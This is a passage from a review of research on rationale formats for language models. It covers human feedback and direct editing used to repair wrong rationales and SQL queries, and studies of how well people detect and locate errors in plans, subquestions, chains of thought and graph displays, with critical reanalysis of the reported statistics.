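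Malaviya and colleagues are more confident, because they tested every pair of formats with a paired bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws new samples from the tested questions and records how often one format's lead disappears. They count a difference as significant at p below 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. Five formats make ten pairs per dataset, or twenty across both datasets, so about two would count as significant by chance even if the formats were equally good. They don't mention correcting for this.

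The paper marks far more than two pairs of formats as significantly different. On Quoref, these are markup-and-mask against each of the other formats, annotated reports against subquestions, and plans against decision trees. On PubMedQA, it marks eight of the ten pairs, all except markup-and-mask against subquestions and markup-and-mask against decision trees.

Some of these significance marks are hard to believe, though. On Quoref, plans scored 38.60 and decision trees 37.50, a difference of less than one answer. A test on about 60 questions shouldn't find that significant, unless it used a different set of cases from the percentages. Also on Quoref, the difference between plans and subquestions is marked as not significant in the row for plans but as significant in the row for subquestions. The firmest contrast is between annotated reports and plans on PubMedQA, where an ordinary unpaired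 test on the inferred counts gives a p of about 0.02. This would pass the usual threshold if it were the only comparison, but allowing for the ten pairs in the dataset would require a p below 0.005.

### Hard questions and easier ones

Questions on which all five formats fail are unusual. The 98 from Quoref are 4% of the questions the system attempted, and the 111 from PubMedQA are 11%.

A question that the model gets wrong in every format may be difficult, but it may also have a doubtful reference answer. The human reader whom Jin and colleagues tested on PubMedQA disagreed with 22% of the final labels. Such disagreements are probably more common among the 111 questions than in the whole dataset. In these cases, the annotator has to argue for an answer that the passage may not support. Questions whose answer is "maybe" may also be overrepresented, if the model rarely gave that answer. The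 vitamin D question looks like one of these, although the paper doesn't print its reference answer.

The medical scores are low, with no format above 20.37%. There are only three possible answers, so someone who knew that the system's first answer was wrong could guess between the other two and be right half the time. This comparison is a little unfair, because the answer stage doesn't know what the system answered before. But the people who wrote the comments did know, and the final answers reflect very little of that knowledge.

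Malaviya and colleagues also report results for questions on which three of the five formats had failed:

| Format | Quoref: edit accuracy | Quoref: final accuracy | PubMedQA: edit accuracy | PubMedQA: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup-and-mask | 70.37 | 62.96 | 64.58 | 33.33 |
| Annotated report | 61.29 | 58.06 | 58.06 | 45.16 |
| Procedural | 52.94 | 58.82 | 51.28 | 33.33 |
| Subquestions | 81.81 | 72.72 | 65.12 | 30.23 |
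| Decision tree | 66.67 | 38.10 | 88.64 | 13.64 |

Final accuracy is much higher here in every format except decision trees, and the formats rank differently. On Quoref, subquestions come first, at 72.72%, and markup-and-mask comes second, after coming last on the harder Quoref questions. That undermines the claim that exposing the reasoning makes a rationale easier to repair. On PubMedQA, plans rise from last place to a tie for second. The annotated report comes first on the medical questions in both sets.

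These percentages are based on even fewer answers. A rate of 72.72% fits 24 answers out of 33, but also 16 out of 22 or 8 out of 11, and the total for plans on Quoref may be as low as 17. The formats also no longer share the same questions, because each format contributes only the questions it got wrong. When subquestions failed and two other formats succeeded, the passage must at least have been manageable, and the repair may have been simple. The order of the formats could therefore come from the questions as much as from the formats, so it would be a mistake to replace the conclusion that plans are best on Quoref with the conclusion that subquestions are.

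On these easier questions, final accuracy for plans on Quoref (58.82%) was higher than edit accuracy (52.94%), so at least one answer must have come out right although the model had not incorporated the comment. The revision stage gives the model a second look at the passage and tells it that the rationale needs correcting, which alone may fix some answers. The paper doesn't report a control condition that would test this.

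The experiment had no control in which the model revised each rationale after being told only that it contained a mistake, or after reading a comment meant for another question. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the 38.60% on Quoref came from what the annotators wrote. This also affects the comparison of formats, since a second attempt may help some formats more than others. Malaviya and colleagues present their results as an upper bound on what automated feedback could achieve by repairing rationales. This assumes that people write better comments than a model would, which the experiment didn't test.

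### When the edit succeeds and the answer is still wrong

In the main experiment, edit accuracy was higher than final accuracy for every format. For PubMedQA, the inferred counts add up to 337 rationales that incorporated the comment and 80 right answers. So in at least 257 cases, the model made the edit the annotator had asked for and the answer was still wrong. For Quoref, the minimum is 52 cases.

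One reason is that a comment can direct the model to the right passage without specifying what to find there. Suppose the model follows the advice on the diplomat question and adds the preceding sentence to the rationale. That sentence mentions both Emily Lamb and her husband, Lord Palmerston. If the model identifies Palmerston as the parent, the answer will still be wrong, even though the model has arguably incorporated the feedback by looking for a parent in the preceding text. The annotator could have prevented this by writing "his mother, Emily", but the rules forbade it.

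On the medical questions, the comment may change the rationale without determining the answer. A revised report on vitamin D might say that the study had no control group but also that 18 of 23 patients had a deficiency. The answer stage then has to choose "yes", "no" or "maybe" based on both facts. Someone used to reading clinical studies would probably choose "maybe", but the comment doesn't specify how much the missing control group should count.

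The gap between incorporating comments and answering correctly was widest for decision trees. On the PubMedQA questions that the model had answered incorrectly in three formats, it incorporated 88.64% of the comments on trees, the highest rate for any format, but answered only 13.64% of the questions correctly, the lowest rate. The inferred counts are 39 edits and 6 correct answers out of 44. The model can correct the question that the annotator objected to without changing the outcomes on the tree's branches. It can also correct the right branch but follow a different one at the answer stage. A written comment about control groups, like the one on the vitamin D tree, doesn't specify which branch to take.

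The comment or the reference answer can also be wrong. A model that faithfully adds a mistaken comment gets credit for the edit but produces a worse rationale. If the reference answer is wrong, an accurate rationale should lead to an answer that the researchers count as an error.

### Invented quotations

Malaviya and colleagues observed that when the model revised a rationale containing quotations, it sometimes misquoted the passage and added information that was not there, though they don't report how often. They point out that the new answer may still be correct even though the rationale is no longer faithful to the source.

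The setup encourages fabrication. The comment asks for something the rationale lacks, and the prompt requires a rationale that can answer the question by itself. If no sentence in the passage fills the gap, the model can either leave the rationale insufficient or make a sentence up. The prompt also requires faithfulness to the passage, but a model that can't meet both requirements has to give one up. In the vitamin D comments, for example, the annotator suggested that the rationale consider "the presence of a control group", perhaps with vitamin D levels from people who never developed the disease. Bruns and colleagues report no such levels in their abstract. A careless reviser might invent a quotation that contains them instead of writing that they are missing.

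Neither measure would catch an invented quotation. It does what the comment asked, so someone checking only for that could count the edit as a success, and if the answer is right, final accuracy also rises. Final accuracy in the three formats that quote the passage may therefore include some answers that rest on made-up evidence. Subquestions and decision trees can contain made-up facts too, but without quotation marks those facts aren't presented as the passage's own words. Anyone using the revised rationales as training data would first have to compare every quotation with the passage. A program can do most of this checking, because a real quotation matches the passage word for word once the bracketed additions are removed.

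### Easy to comment on, hard to repair

Annotators rated markup-and-mask the easiest format to comment on. Malaviya and colleagues suggest this is because missing information is easy to point out, and markup-and-mask rationales lacked information most often. But the ease ratings did not correspond to successful repairs. Markup-and-mask had the lowest final accuracy on the hard Quoref questions and ranked third of five on the hard medical ones.

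After a comment like "Something is missing", the model still has to find the missing sentence, quote it and resolve its references. On PubMedQA, the model incorporated 71.03% of the comments on markup-and-mask, the highest rate of any format, so the comments were evidently easy to act on as well as easy to write, but they didn't lead to many right answers. A developer who chose the format annotators said was easiest would have picked markup-and-mask, and would have recovered fewer answers on the hard questions in both datasets than with an annotated report.

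Easier formats weren't always faster either. On PubMedQA, annotators were fastest with markup-and-mask, at 379 seconds. On Quoref, they spent 397 seconds on it, which tied it with decision trees as the slowest format. Annotators spent about 32 minutes on all five rationales for one question on Quoref and 36 minutes on PubMedQA.

Dividing the time by the final accuracy gives a rough estimate of the annotator time needed for each recovered answer. On Quoref, this is about 16 minutes with plans and 22 with markup-and-mask. On PubMedQA, it is 35 minutes with annotated reports and 84 with plans. At $15 an hour, without bonuses, correcting one answer to a three-way PubMedQA question costs about $9 with annotated reports or $21 with plans, even though the annotator could see the right answer from the beginning.

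## Correcting the steps directly instead of describing the fault

In the repair experiment, the model often made the change an annotator had asked for and still got the answer wrong. An annotator who knows what a step should contain could instead edit the step directly and let the system redo everything after it. On the diplomat question, the annotator would add the missing Locate-entity operation to the plan, and the system would carry it out without interpreting a comment.

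Correcting steps directly works only if the system can identify where each step begins and ends, and which later steps use its result. Plans and subquestions come close to providing this information, but plain text doesn't. Suppose a model writes a paragraph stating that the hands have 54 bones and the feet have 52, and concludes that the hands have more. If an annotator changes 52 to 56, the conclusion contradicts the corrected count. The system can either leave the contradiction or have the model rewrite the rest of the paragraph, which may also change correct sentences.

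Much of the evidence on editing steps comes from text-to-SQL, in which a model turns an ordinary question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each clause of a query does one job (WHERE keeps the rows that meet a condition), so a program can use fixed rules to translate the query into English clause by clause. The translation describes what the query does, but not how the model came to write it. Users can run the query and look at the result, and researchers can compare the query with a reference query. The text-to-SQL studies below all take their questions from Spider, a benchmark that covers about 200 databases.

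### Commenting on a wrong query

In *Speak to your Parser*, Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020) had ten crowd workers who knew no SQL read stepwise explanations of queries and comment on the mistakes. The workers could use at most 15 words per comment and were told not to rewrite the steps. Each comment took about six minutes. The workers did well: they recognised 96.4% of the correct queries that the researchers had mixed in, and 81.5% of a sample of 200 comments fully described the correction.

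The models were much worse at using the comments, and the best one corrected only 25.2% of the wrong queries. When the researchers paired queries with comments written for other queries, the share fell to 5.6%. This control, which the repair experiment lacked, shows that the model relied on what the annotators wrote.

*NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to convert each comment into a list of additions and removals, which a program then applies to the query. This corrected 41.2% of the wrong queries but left 16.9% with more errors than before. A version that never saw the comments still corrected 19.8%, because it had learned the typical mistakes of the system that wrote the queries. Comments raised overall accuracy by 20.3 points for the weakest query-writing system and by 4.3 for the strongest. The scoring ignores the values in filters, so a query that filters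 on the wrong month can still count as correct.

### One wrong filter, corrected both ways

One of NL-EDIT's failures involved a perfectly clear comment. The question was "Which city and country is the Alton airport at?", and the query was:

```
SELECT City, Country
FROM airports
WHERE AirportName = 'Alton' AND Country = 'USA'
```

The question doesn't require the second condition. The annotator asked the model to remove the phrase "and country equals USA", but the model removed both conditions, leaving a query that lists the city and country of every airport in the table.

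Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, built a system called STEPS in which users edit the explanation itself. For the airport query, it would look roughly like this (constructed):

1. In table airports.
2. Keep the records where the airport name is Alton and the country is USA.
3. Return the city and the country.

The user deletes "and the country is USA" from step 2, and STEPS regenerates only the clause for that step. The edited step still contains the condition about Alton, so the model doesn't have to infer that the condition should stay. If the user only replaces one column name or value with another, a program makes the change without a model.

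The model can still misinterpret an edited step. In one test, the step referred to categories whose total therapy cost exceeded 1,000, but the model applied the condition to single rows instead of totals. Column names that occur in several tables also led to errors. These mistakes mostly stay within the edited step, whereas with comments they can spread to other parts of the query. Among the single-error queries that NL-EDIT failed to correct, 29% received the right edit along with irrelevant ones.

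Editing a step demands more of the annotator than commenting on it. A commenter can point out a fault without knowing how to fix it, as the instructions of Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah explicitly allowed, but an editor has to write the correct step in terms that fit the data. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that its own first author produced a query for the citizenship "French" when the database had "France". On the vitamin D question, an editor would have to decide what the missing control group implies for the answer, a decision the written comments left to the model.

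An annotator who replaces "Asclepius" with "Astarte" also supplies the answer, but when an annotator removes a filter, the database still has to find the city. This difference is one reason to be careful about applying the database results to rationales like those in the repair experiment.

The two methods also produce different data. A comment records, in the annotator's words, what was wrong, but someone still has to supply the corrected query, which in the 2020 study came from Spider. An edit records the old and new versions of a step and, once the user accepts the result, provides a complete corrected query. It doesn't record why the user made the change, and the steps the user didn't change may be correct or just unread.

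A correction model that relies on comments also takes more human work to train. Elgohary and colleagues trained NL-EDIT on 7,481 examples with human comments and 50,000 artificial examples, while Tian and colleagues generated the 83,000 training pairs for STEPS automatically from existing queries.

### Whether people repair more queries by editing

Tian, Zhang and their colleagues compared STEPS with two other systems. MISP asks the user yes/no questions about what the query should include, and DIY offers drop-down menus for replacing parts of it. The 24 participants came from mailing lists at Purdue University. Ten had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and four were fluent. Each participant used all three systems and had ten minutes for eight tasks on each.

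| System | How the user corrects the query | Tasks completed | Completed correctly | Accuracy on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | answers questions | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |
| DIY | picks from menus | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| STEPS | edits the explanation | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |

This works out to less than two minutes per correct query with STEPS, about three with DIY and about six with MISP. The differences are large for such a small sample, but editing may not be the only cause. Seventeen participants strongly agreed that the explanations in STEPS helped them understand the query, while 14 found queries hard to understand or check with MISP or DIY. Some of the advantage could come from reading the steps. To separate the effect of editing from that of reading, one group would have to edit an explanation while another commented on the same one. The researchers tried to include NL-EDIT but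 couldn't get it to run.

The STEPS paper compares STEPS with NL-EDIT only by benchmark scores, 97.9% against 66.6%, which is misleading. The STEPS score comes from a program that simulated a perfect user with access to the correct query, while NL-EDIT's score comes from the comments of real crowd workers. About a quarter of the wrong queries in the NL-EDIT test had no comment, and the score counts them as failures.

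SQLucid builds on STEPS by letting users see the data that each phrase refers to and the result after each step. Thirty university students got 85% of the tasks they completed right with it, compared with 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP. Counting the tasks they skipped or never reached, they got about 70% of all eight right with SQLucid. When the first query was wrong, they needed an average of 1.8 edits to fix it. Their SQL expertise made no significant difference, although only five of them were fluent.

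This may not be an independent confirmation. Both studies report averages of 3.0 completed tasks for MISP and 5.4 for DIY, and sessions of 79 minutes. The match could be a coincidence, or the studies could share some of their data.

Tian and colleagues also tested SQLucid's extra features with eight people. Accuracy was 81.6% with only the plain, editable explanation and 84.3% with all the features on. The features seem to have helped more with speed, since participants completed 6.4 tasks with them and 4.9 without. In another test, the first author, an expert who helped build the system, got 89 of 100 tasks right in 1.9 minutes each.

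*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) gives less encouraging results. Twenty-six people at a private American university repaired queries that were all wrong to begin with. They edited the SQL directly or had help from DIY, a graph of the query, or MISP's dialogue:

| Method | Queries repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% | 110 seconds |
| DIY | 56% | 111 seconds |
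| Graph | 60% | 116 seconds |
| MISP | 53% | 129 seconds |

Neither the accuracies nor the times differed significantly. On easy queries, direct editing was the fastest, at 32 seconds compared with 56 to 96 for the other methods. Participants in this study could always edit the SQL by hand, which the STEPS study didn't allow, and this probably narrowed the differences. None of the methods let people edit an explanation, so the results don't contradict those for STEPS, but they cast doubt on the idea that seeing an explanation is enough to help people repair more queries.

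Most participants found DIY useful for identifying errors, but half thought it was no use for repairing them. The menus could only replace parts of a query, so users had to add or delete clauses by hand. This is a serious limitation because 31% of the necessary edits in Elgohary and colleagues' data were insertions and 11% were deletions. Insertions were also common in *Towards Transparent Interactive Semantic Parsing via Step-by-Step Correction* (2021), where the user can replace, insert or delete whole subquestions. About 37% of the subquestions needed replacing and 23% had to be inserted, but only about 1% needed deleting. An editable format therefore has to let annotators add steps that the model left out.

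### Editing the reasoning of newer models

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Their prototype, HIPPO, uses a second model to divide the trace into topics and subtopics and displays them as a tree. Users can edit, add, delete or regenerate any part. HIPPO also pauses to prompt them for details about their situation that the reasoning depends on, such as their budget for a trip. DeepSeek-R1 then answers again, with the edited reasoning in place of the original.

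Sixteen people, recruited through personal contacts, tried both HIPPO and a version that showed the reasoning as plain, editable text. Each version came with an everyday dilemma, such as whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 with HIPPO and 4.19 with plain text. They also found the reasoning easier to understand with HIPPO (6.44 against 5.19). Their satisfaction with the answers didn't differ significantly between the two versions.

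Both versions allowed editing, so this study comes closer to comparing formats than the database studies do. But only HIPPO paused to ask questions, and Pang and colleagues attribute some of the sense of control to those pauses. The dilemmas also have no right answer, so the study can't show whether editing corrected anything.

Participants rarely edited the tree unless HIPPO asked them something. With plain text, only four typed in their own experiences or opinions. One participant said of the plain version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start". Another saw no need to change reasoning that made sense.

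Editing a reasoning trace also controls the answer less reliably than editing a query does. A database runs whatever query it receives, so removing a filter always takes effect, but DeepSeek-R1 may give an answer that doesn't follow from the edited reasoning. To measure how often the answer does follow, researchers would need questions with known answers, traces with known errors, and people who can find the wrong step in a long trace. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, designed a graph display for finding wrong steps, but not for correcting them.

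## Finding and locating errors in different formats

Annotators in the repair experiment knew from the start that every answer was wrong. Usually an annotator has to discover that an answer is wrong and then find the wrong step before commenting on it or editing it. Two recent studies tested how well people do this when they don't know which rationales contain errors. Their results seem to conflict, since plain step-by-step text did best in one study and worst in the other.

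### What to count

The detection rate is the share of faulty rationales in which the reader reports an error. Localisation is stricter because the reader must also name the step that contains the error. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct rationales in which the reader reports an error.

Suppose two readers each check ten faulty rationales and ten correct ones (the figures are constructed). The last two rows give the accuracy they would have if they behaved in the same way on a different mix:

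| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Right step named | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False alarms | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Accuracy, half of the rationales faulty | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy, nine in ten faulty | 96% | 64% |
| Accuracy, one in ten faulty | 64% | 96% |

Accuracy here means the share of rationales that the reader correctly judges to be faulty or sound. If π is the share of faulty rationales, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

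$$\text{accuracy}=\pi d+(1-\pi)(1-f)$$

So accuracy depends on the mix of rationales as well as on the reader. When nine in ten rationales are faulty, someone who reports an error every time without reading them scores 90%. A developer whose model is usually right should prefer reader B, because reader A would send back unneeded corrections to 40% of the good rationales.

Localisation accuracy can also be calculated in two ways. Reader B reported an error in six of the ten faulty rationales and named the right step in all six. B's accuracy is 60% across all faulty rationales, or 100% across those in which B reported an error.

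Researchers usually measure these rates by error injection, in which they take a correct rationale and put a mistake into it. One school problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A solution with an injected error might look like this (constructed):

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, or 5 feet.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, or 12 feet.
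3. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

The correct length is 10 feet, and the correct area is 50 square feet. An annotator who objects to step 3 has detected the error but not located it, because step 3 multiplies its two numbers correctly. If the annotator then tells the model to fix step 3, the model may change the area from 60 to 50 but leave the length at 12.

When researchers inject an error, they know which step is wrong, but models also make mistakes that aren't confined to one step. In *Graphionale* (2026), a study of rationales drawn as graphs, coders examined 60 rationales that had led to wrong answers. They found invented or false content in 26, but in 10 the model had left out a crucial constraint. If the problem is an omission, "Which step is wrong?" may have no good answer. A model can also misunderstand the question from the start, as in the diplomat example, where all five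 rationales dealt with the son instead of the parent.

### Six formats, each in the model's own words

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 answer the same questions in six ways:

- For a direct answer, the prompt contained only the question and any accompanying text.
- For plain chain of thought, the prompt added "Let's think step by step".
- For self-consistency, the model wrote five chains of thought, and the majority answer won.
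- Plan-and-Solve had the model write a plan and then carry it out.
- Least-to-Most had it divide the problem into at most six smaller questions and answer them in order, with each answer available to the next.
- Buffer of Thoughts had it pick a general template from a store of solution methods and apply it to the problem.

Least-to-Most resembles the subquestions in the repair experiment. Plan-and-Solve resembles the procedural rationale less closely, because the model writes its plan freely instead of choosing from four operations.

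The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), HotPotQA (questions that require facts from several texts) and BBH (logic puzzles and similar tasks). Lim and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5 had answered it correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of 140. This filter prevents a format from looking bad because the model made more mistakes with it. The filter also selects for easy questions, and the rationales averaged fewer than four steps.

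The researchers then injected errors into the rationales for nine of the questions. Each error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. The 50 participants, students who had heard about the study in class, each received one of these questions in all six formats, in random order. Only some of the six versions contained errors. They could answer "No error", name a step, or choose "I cannot determine".

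The appendix gives the counts behind the percentages. The paper calculates localisation only from the faulty rationales in which a participant named a step. The fourth column below recalculates it for all faulty rationales, including those in which the participant reported no error or couldn't decide:

| Format | Errors detected | Right step, when a step was named | Right step, all faulty rationales | False alarms |
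|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 58% | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 88% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65% | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50% | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73% | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44% | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

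Self-consistency has three times as many judgements because participants judged three chains separately.

Participants detected between 92% and 96% of the errors in every format, so the format made no visible difference to detection. The rates may be this high because everyone saw the same question several times and could notice, for example, that a bathroom 10 feet long in one version was 12 feet long in the next.

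The formats differed much more in how well participants located errors. Participants named the right step in 21 of 24 faulty chains of thought, but in only 12 of 24 faulty Plan-and-Solve rationales (exact test, p of about 0.01). One possible reason is that a plan may mention a quantity before the step that calculates it, so the reader could attribute the error to either place.

The p-value still makes this result look more secure than it is, because the 24 judgements for Plan-and-Solve concern only six faulty rationales. One or two badly placed errors could account for much of the gap, and participants' answers about the type of error give some reason to suspect this. Those who named a step also had to choose the type of error from a list. Among those who had found the right step, 10 of 21 chose the same type as the researchers with plain chain of thought, but none of 12 did with Plan-and-Solve.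 The researchers' answer key may therefore be wrong about what the errors in the Plan-and-Solve rationales are.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Lim and colleagues point out that the rate for Least-to-Most was 2.7 times the rate for plain chain of thought, but this compares five false alarms out of 24 with two out of 26. The first is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 40%, and the second with one from 2% to 24%. The researchers also counted "I cannot determine" as a report of an error, so a participant who was unsure about a correct rationale added to the false alarms. A few such answers could change how the formats rank.

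The tasks behind these figures differ too. For HotPotQA, the researchers injected errors only into Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, because the other formats didn't allow a clean factual edit. Every HotPotQA rationale in the other four formats was therefore correct, so the correct chains of thought probably included a larger share of factual questions than the correct Least-to-Most rationales did. If people raise more false alarms over logic puzzles than over facts, Least-to-Most would do worse for a reason unrelated to its format. The comparison between Plan-and-Solve and plain chain of thought is fairer, because neither had errors injected for HotPotQA, but the difference is again only three false alarms.

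The figures for the direct answer are also odd because a direct answer has no real steps in which to locate an error. GPT-5 must have written some lines of working without being asked, and participants chose among those. Lim and colleagues concede that their procedure suits this format poorly, and the 60% is best ignored.

On a separate question with no injected errors, participants marked the step where the reasoning changed to a different approach. They marked such a step in 60% of Plan-and-Solve rationales and 64% of Buffer of Thoughts rationales, the two formats that show a change most clearly. But they also marked one in 48% of the direct answers, so many of these responses may have been guesses.

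Participants also picked the step they thought contributed most to the answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.30 for plain chain of thought, 0.26 for Plan-and-Solve, 0.19 for Least-to-Most and 0.11 for Buffer of Thoughts. Dividing a problem into labelled parts evidently didn't help these participants agree on which part mattered most.

### Which formats people liked and trusted

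At the end, 13 of the 50 participants chose Plan-and-Solve as the most helpful format for evaluating answers, while plain chain of thought and Least-to-Most got 11 votes each. Buffer of Thoughts got seven, the direct answer three and self-consistency none, and five people saw no difference. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decomposition but perform better with plain steps. However, Plan-and-Solve led by only two votes, which is weak evidence of a preference.

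The answers to narrower questions were mixed. Sixteen participants said plain chain of thought made wrong steps easiest to detect and nine said Least-to-Most did, which fits how well they did with plain steps. But 13 said Least-to-Most made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, compared with 10 for plain chain of thought. Least-to-Most also led by 16 votes to 6 as the format that helped them evaluate a solution critically. This last gap is the best evidence that people misjudge which format helps them, though the false-alarm rate for Least-to-Most is uncertain.

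Plain chain of thought also received the highest ratings for trust and clarity. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their willingness to rely on it at 4.04, compared with 3.88 for Plan-and-Solve and 3.52 for Least-to-Most. For ease of understanding, the ratings were 4.12, 3.62 and 3.28. On a scale where 1 means "I would definitely verify it", average ratings ranged from 1.84 for the direct answer to 2.64 for Plan-and-Solve. People were therefore least inclined to check the format that got the most votes, which Lim and colleagues consider a risk.

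These ratings can't show that anyone trusted a rationale too much, because they came from a third question, again without injected errors, so people were right to trust the rationales. Measuring over-reliance requires faulty rationales that people can wrongly accept.

### Four displays of the same steps

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the content fixed and changed how it appeared on screen. They used GSM8K problems, including the bathroom problem, with solutions of four to seven steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tagged each solution's facts, steps, formulas and variables. A model then turned the tagged text into four displays using fixed templates.

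The plain display shows ordinary paragraphs with the formulas written out. The interactive text display divides the same kind of text into highlighted segments that appear one at a time. The code-like display writes each step as a line such as `length_ft = length_in / 12` (an invented example). The graph shows quantities as boxes and operations as links between them.

Unlike plain text, all three interactive displays also keep the problem in a panel on the left, with a summary of its key values underneath. Each variable has its own colour wherever it appears, and buttons let the reader move back and forth through the steps.

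The participants were 129 undergraduates at two American universities. Zhou and colleagues excluded four whose average time per question was below 20 or above 400 seconds. Each participant used only one display and judged ten solutions. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error, such as a wrong operator, a faulty unit conversion or a missing step.

| Display | Accuracy | Right step named | Average time per question |
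|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Participants were significantly more accurate with each interactive display than with plain text, and significantly better at identifying the step that contained the error. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three interactive displays, so the study doesn't establish that the graph is the best of them.

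Nine of the ten solutions each participant saw were faulty, so a participant who always answered "incorrect" would have scored 90%, more than the average for any display. A display could therefore raise accuracy just by making people more suspicious. The study provides little data for testing this because each participant saw only one correct solution, which gives about 31 chances for a false alarm per display if the groups were similar in size.

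Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They argue that a balanced test would have needed nine correct solutions to match the nine faulty ones, and that 18 questions would have tired participants. But they could have kept the test at ten questions by giving each participant five faulty and five correct solutions and spreading the nine error types across participants.

The printed averages at least allow a rough estimate of how many errors participants detected. Participants with plain text judged an average of 7.35 solutions out of ten correctly. The correct solution accounts for at most one of these, so they detected between 71% and 82% of the errors. The same calculation for the graph gives between 84% and 95%. People therefore detected more errors with the graph, regardless of how they judged the correct solution.

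Localisation is even better evidence, because a reader who only suspects an error doesn't know which step to name. Choosing at random among four to seven steps would be right between 14% and 25% of the time. Localisation accuracy was 19 points higher with the graph than with plain text, which is hard to explain unless people were reading the steps more successfully.

At least two of the test results that Zhou and colleagues report are probably copying errors. They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks, to check whether the four groups differed at all. They print the same result, H = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for accuracy, for naming the right step and for time. Three such different outcomes would almost never give the same H to two decimal places.

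The printed value for time also fits badly with the rest of the data. The averages are within seven seconds of each other, the standard deviations are around 40 seconds, and no pair of displays differed significantly. The study therefore gives no good reason to think any display is faster. The results for accuracy and localisation don't depend only on the doubtful value, because the comparisons with plain text have their own test statistics. The differences between interactive text and plain text are only just significant, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.045.

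Zhou and colleagues also compared the displays on each of the nine error types and found no significant difference for any of them. They interpret this as a sign that the benefit applies to errors in general. But each person saw only one question of each type, so the comparison is too small to show whether a graph helps more with unit conversions, for example, than with missing steps.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

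The two studies share only one format, plain chain of thought. Lim and colleagues didn't test a graph or interactive text, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test plans or subquestions. People may well locate errors better in plain steps than in a plan, and better still when the steps come with colours and buttons.

The studies also differed in what they varied. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the model wrote a separate text for each prompting method. The Plan-and-Solve prompt, for example, instructed the model to extract the relevant variables, make a plan and calculate intermediate values. The researchers point out that a rationale written to those instructions may differ from a chain of thought in length, wording and detail, as well as in having a plan. Any of these differences could have made the errors harder to locate.

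Zhou and colleagues avoided that problem by presenting the same solution in four formats, but they changed several features of the display at once. Their interactive text keeps the ordinary sentences of a chain of thought and adds the panels, summary, colours and controls. It raised localisation by 13 points over plain text, and the graph raised it by another six. The interactive text therefore achieved about two-thirds of the graph's advantage over plain text.

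The summary may have been especially useful because it lists the problem's key values. A reader can spot a miscopied number by checking it against the list, while someone with plain text has to search the problem again. Participants also rated the separate features. For example, 97% of those with the graph were neutral or positive about seeing one step at a time. But these ratings can't show how much any feature contributed, because nobody used a display without it.

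Even the plain chain-of-thought formats may have differed between the two studies. Lim and colleagues had participants pick the faulty step from a numbered list of the rationale's steps, while Zhou and colleagues had them type its number into a box. If the list helped people separate one step from the next, plain chain of thought in Lim and colleagues' study already had some of the advantages of the interactive text in Zhou and colleagues' study.

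An experiment that separated these influences would have to change structure, wording and interactivity independently. The researchers could start with one set of facts and one error, and write them into each structure with as few changes as possible. For the bathroom problem, the faulty step might appear like this (constructed):

| Structure | The faulty step |
|---|---|
| Plain steps | "The length is 120 inches, or 12 feet." |
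| Subquestions | "What is the length in feet? 120 inches, or 12 feet." |
| Graph | An arrow from "length: 120 inches" to "length: 12 feet" |

Each structure would come in a static version and one with step controls, both without colours or a summary. This would show whether a graph still helps when it is static. A second set would measure the effect of wording by using whatever the model writes when someone asks it for each format. Three structures, two levels of interactivity and two kinds of wording make twelve versions.

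Structure and wording can't be completely separated, because a subquestion has to be worded as a question and a plan has to list steps before they are carried out. But the comparison would still show whether the extra words or the layout had the larger effect.

Participants should see a new question each time, so that they can't find the error by comparing two versions. About half of the rationales should be correct. The study would also need about 130 independent judgements of correct rationales for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 8% and 20%. Lim and colleagues had around 25 for most formats. Asking each person for more judgements would help, but less than recruiting more people, because some readers are more suspicious than others whatever the format.

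### Traces with dozens of steps

The rationales in both experiments had few enough steps to fit on a screen. Reasoning models can write traces with more than a hundred steps, in which they try an approach, abandon it, return to it and check the result several times. A reader may have trouble even finding the steps the answer depends on.

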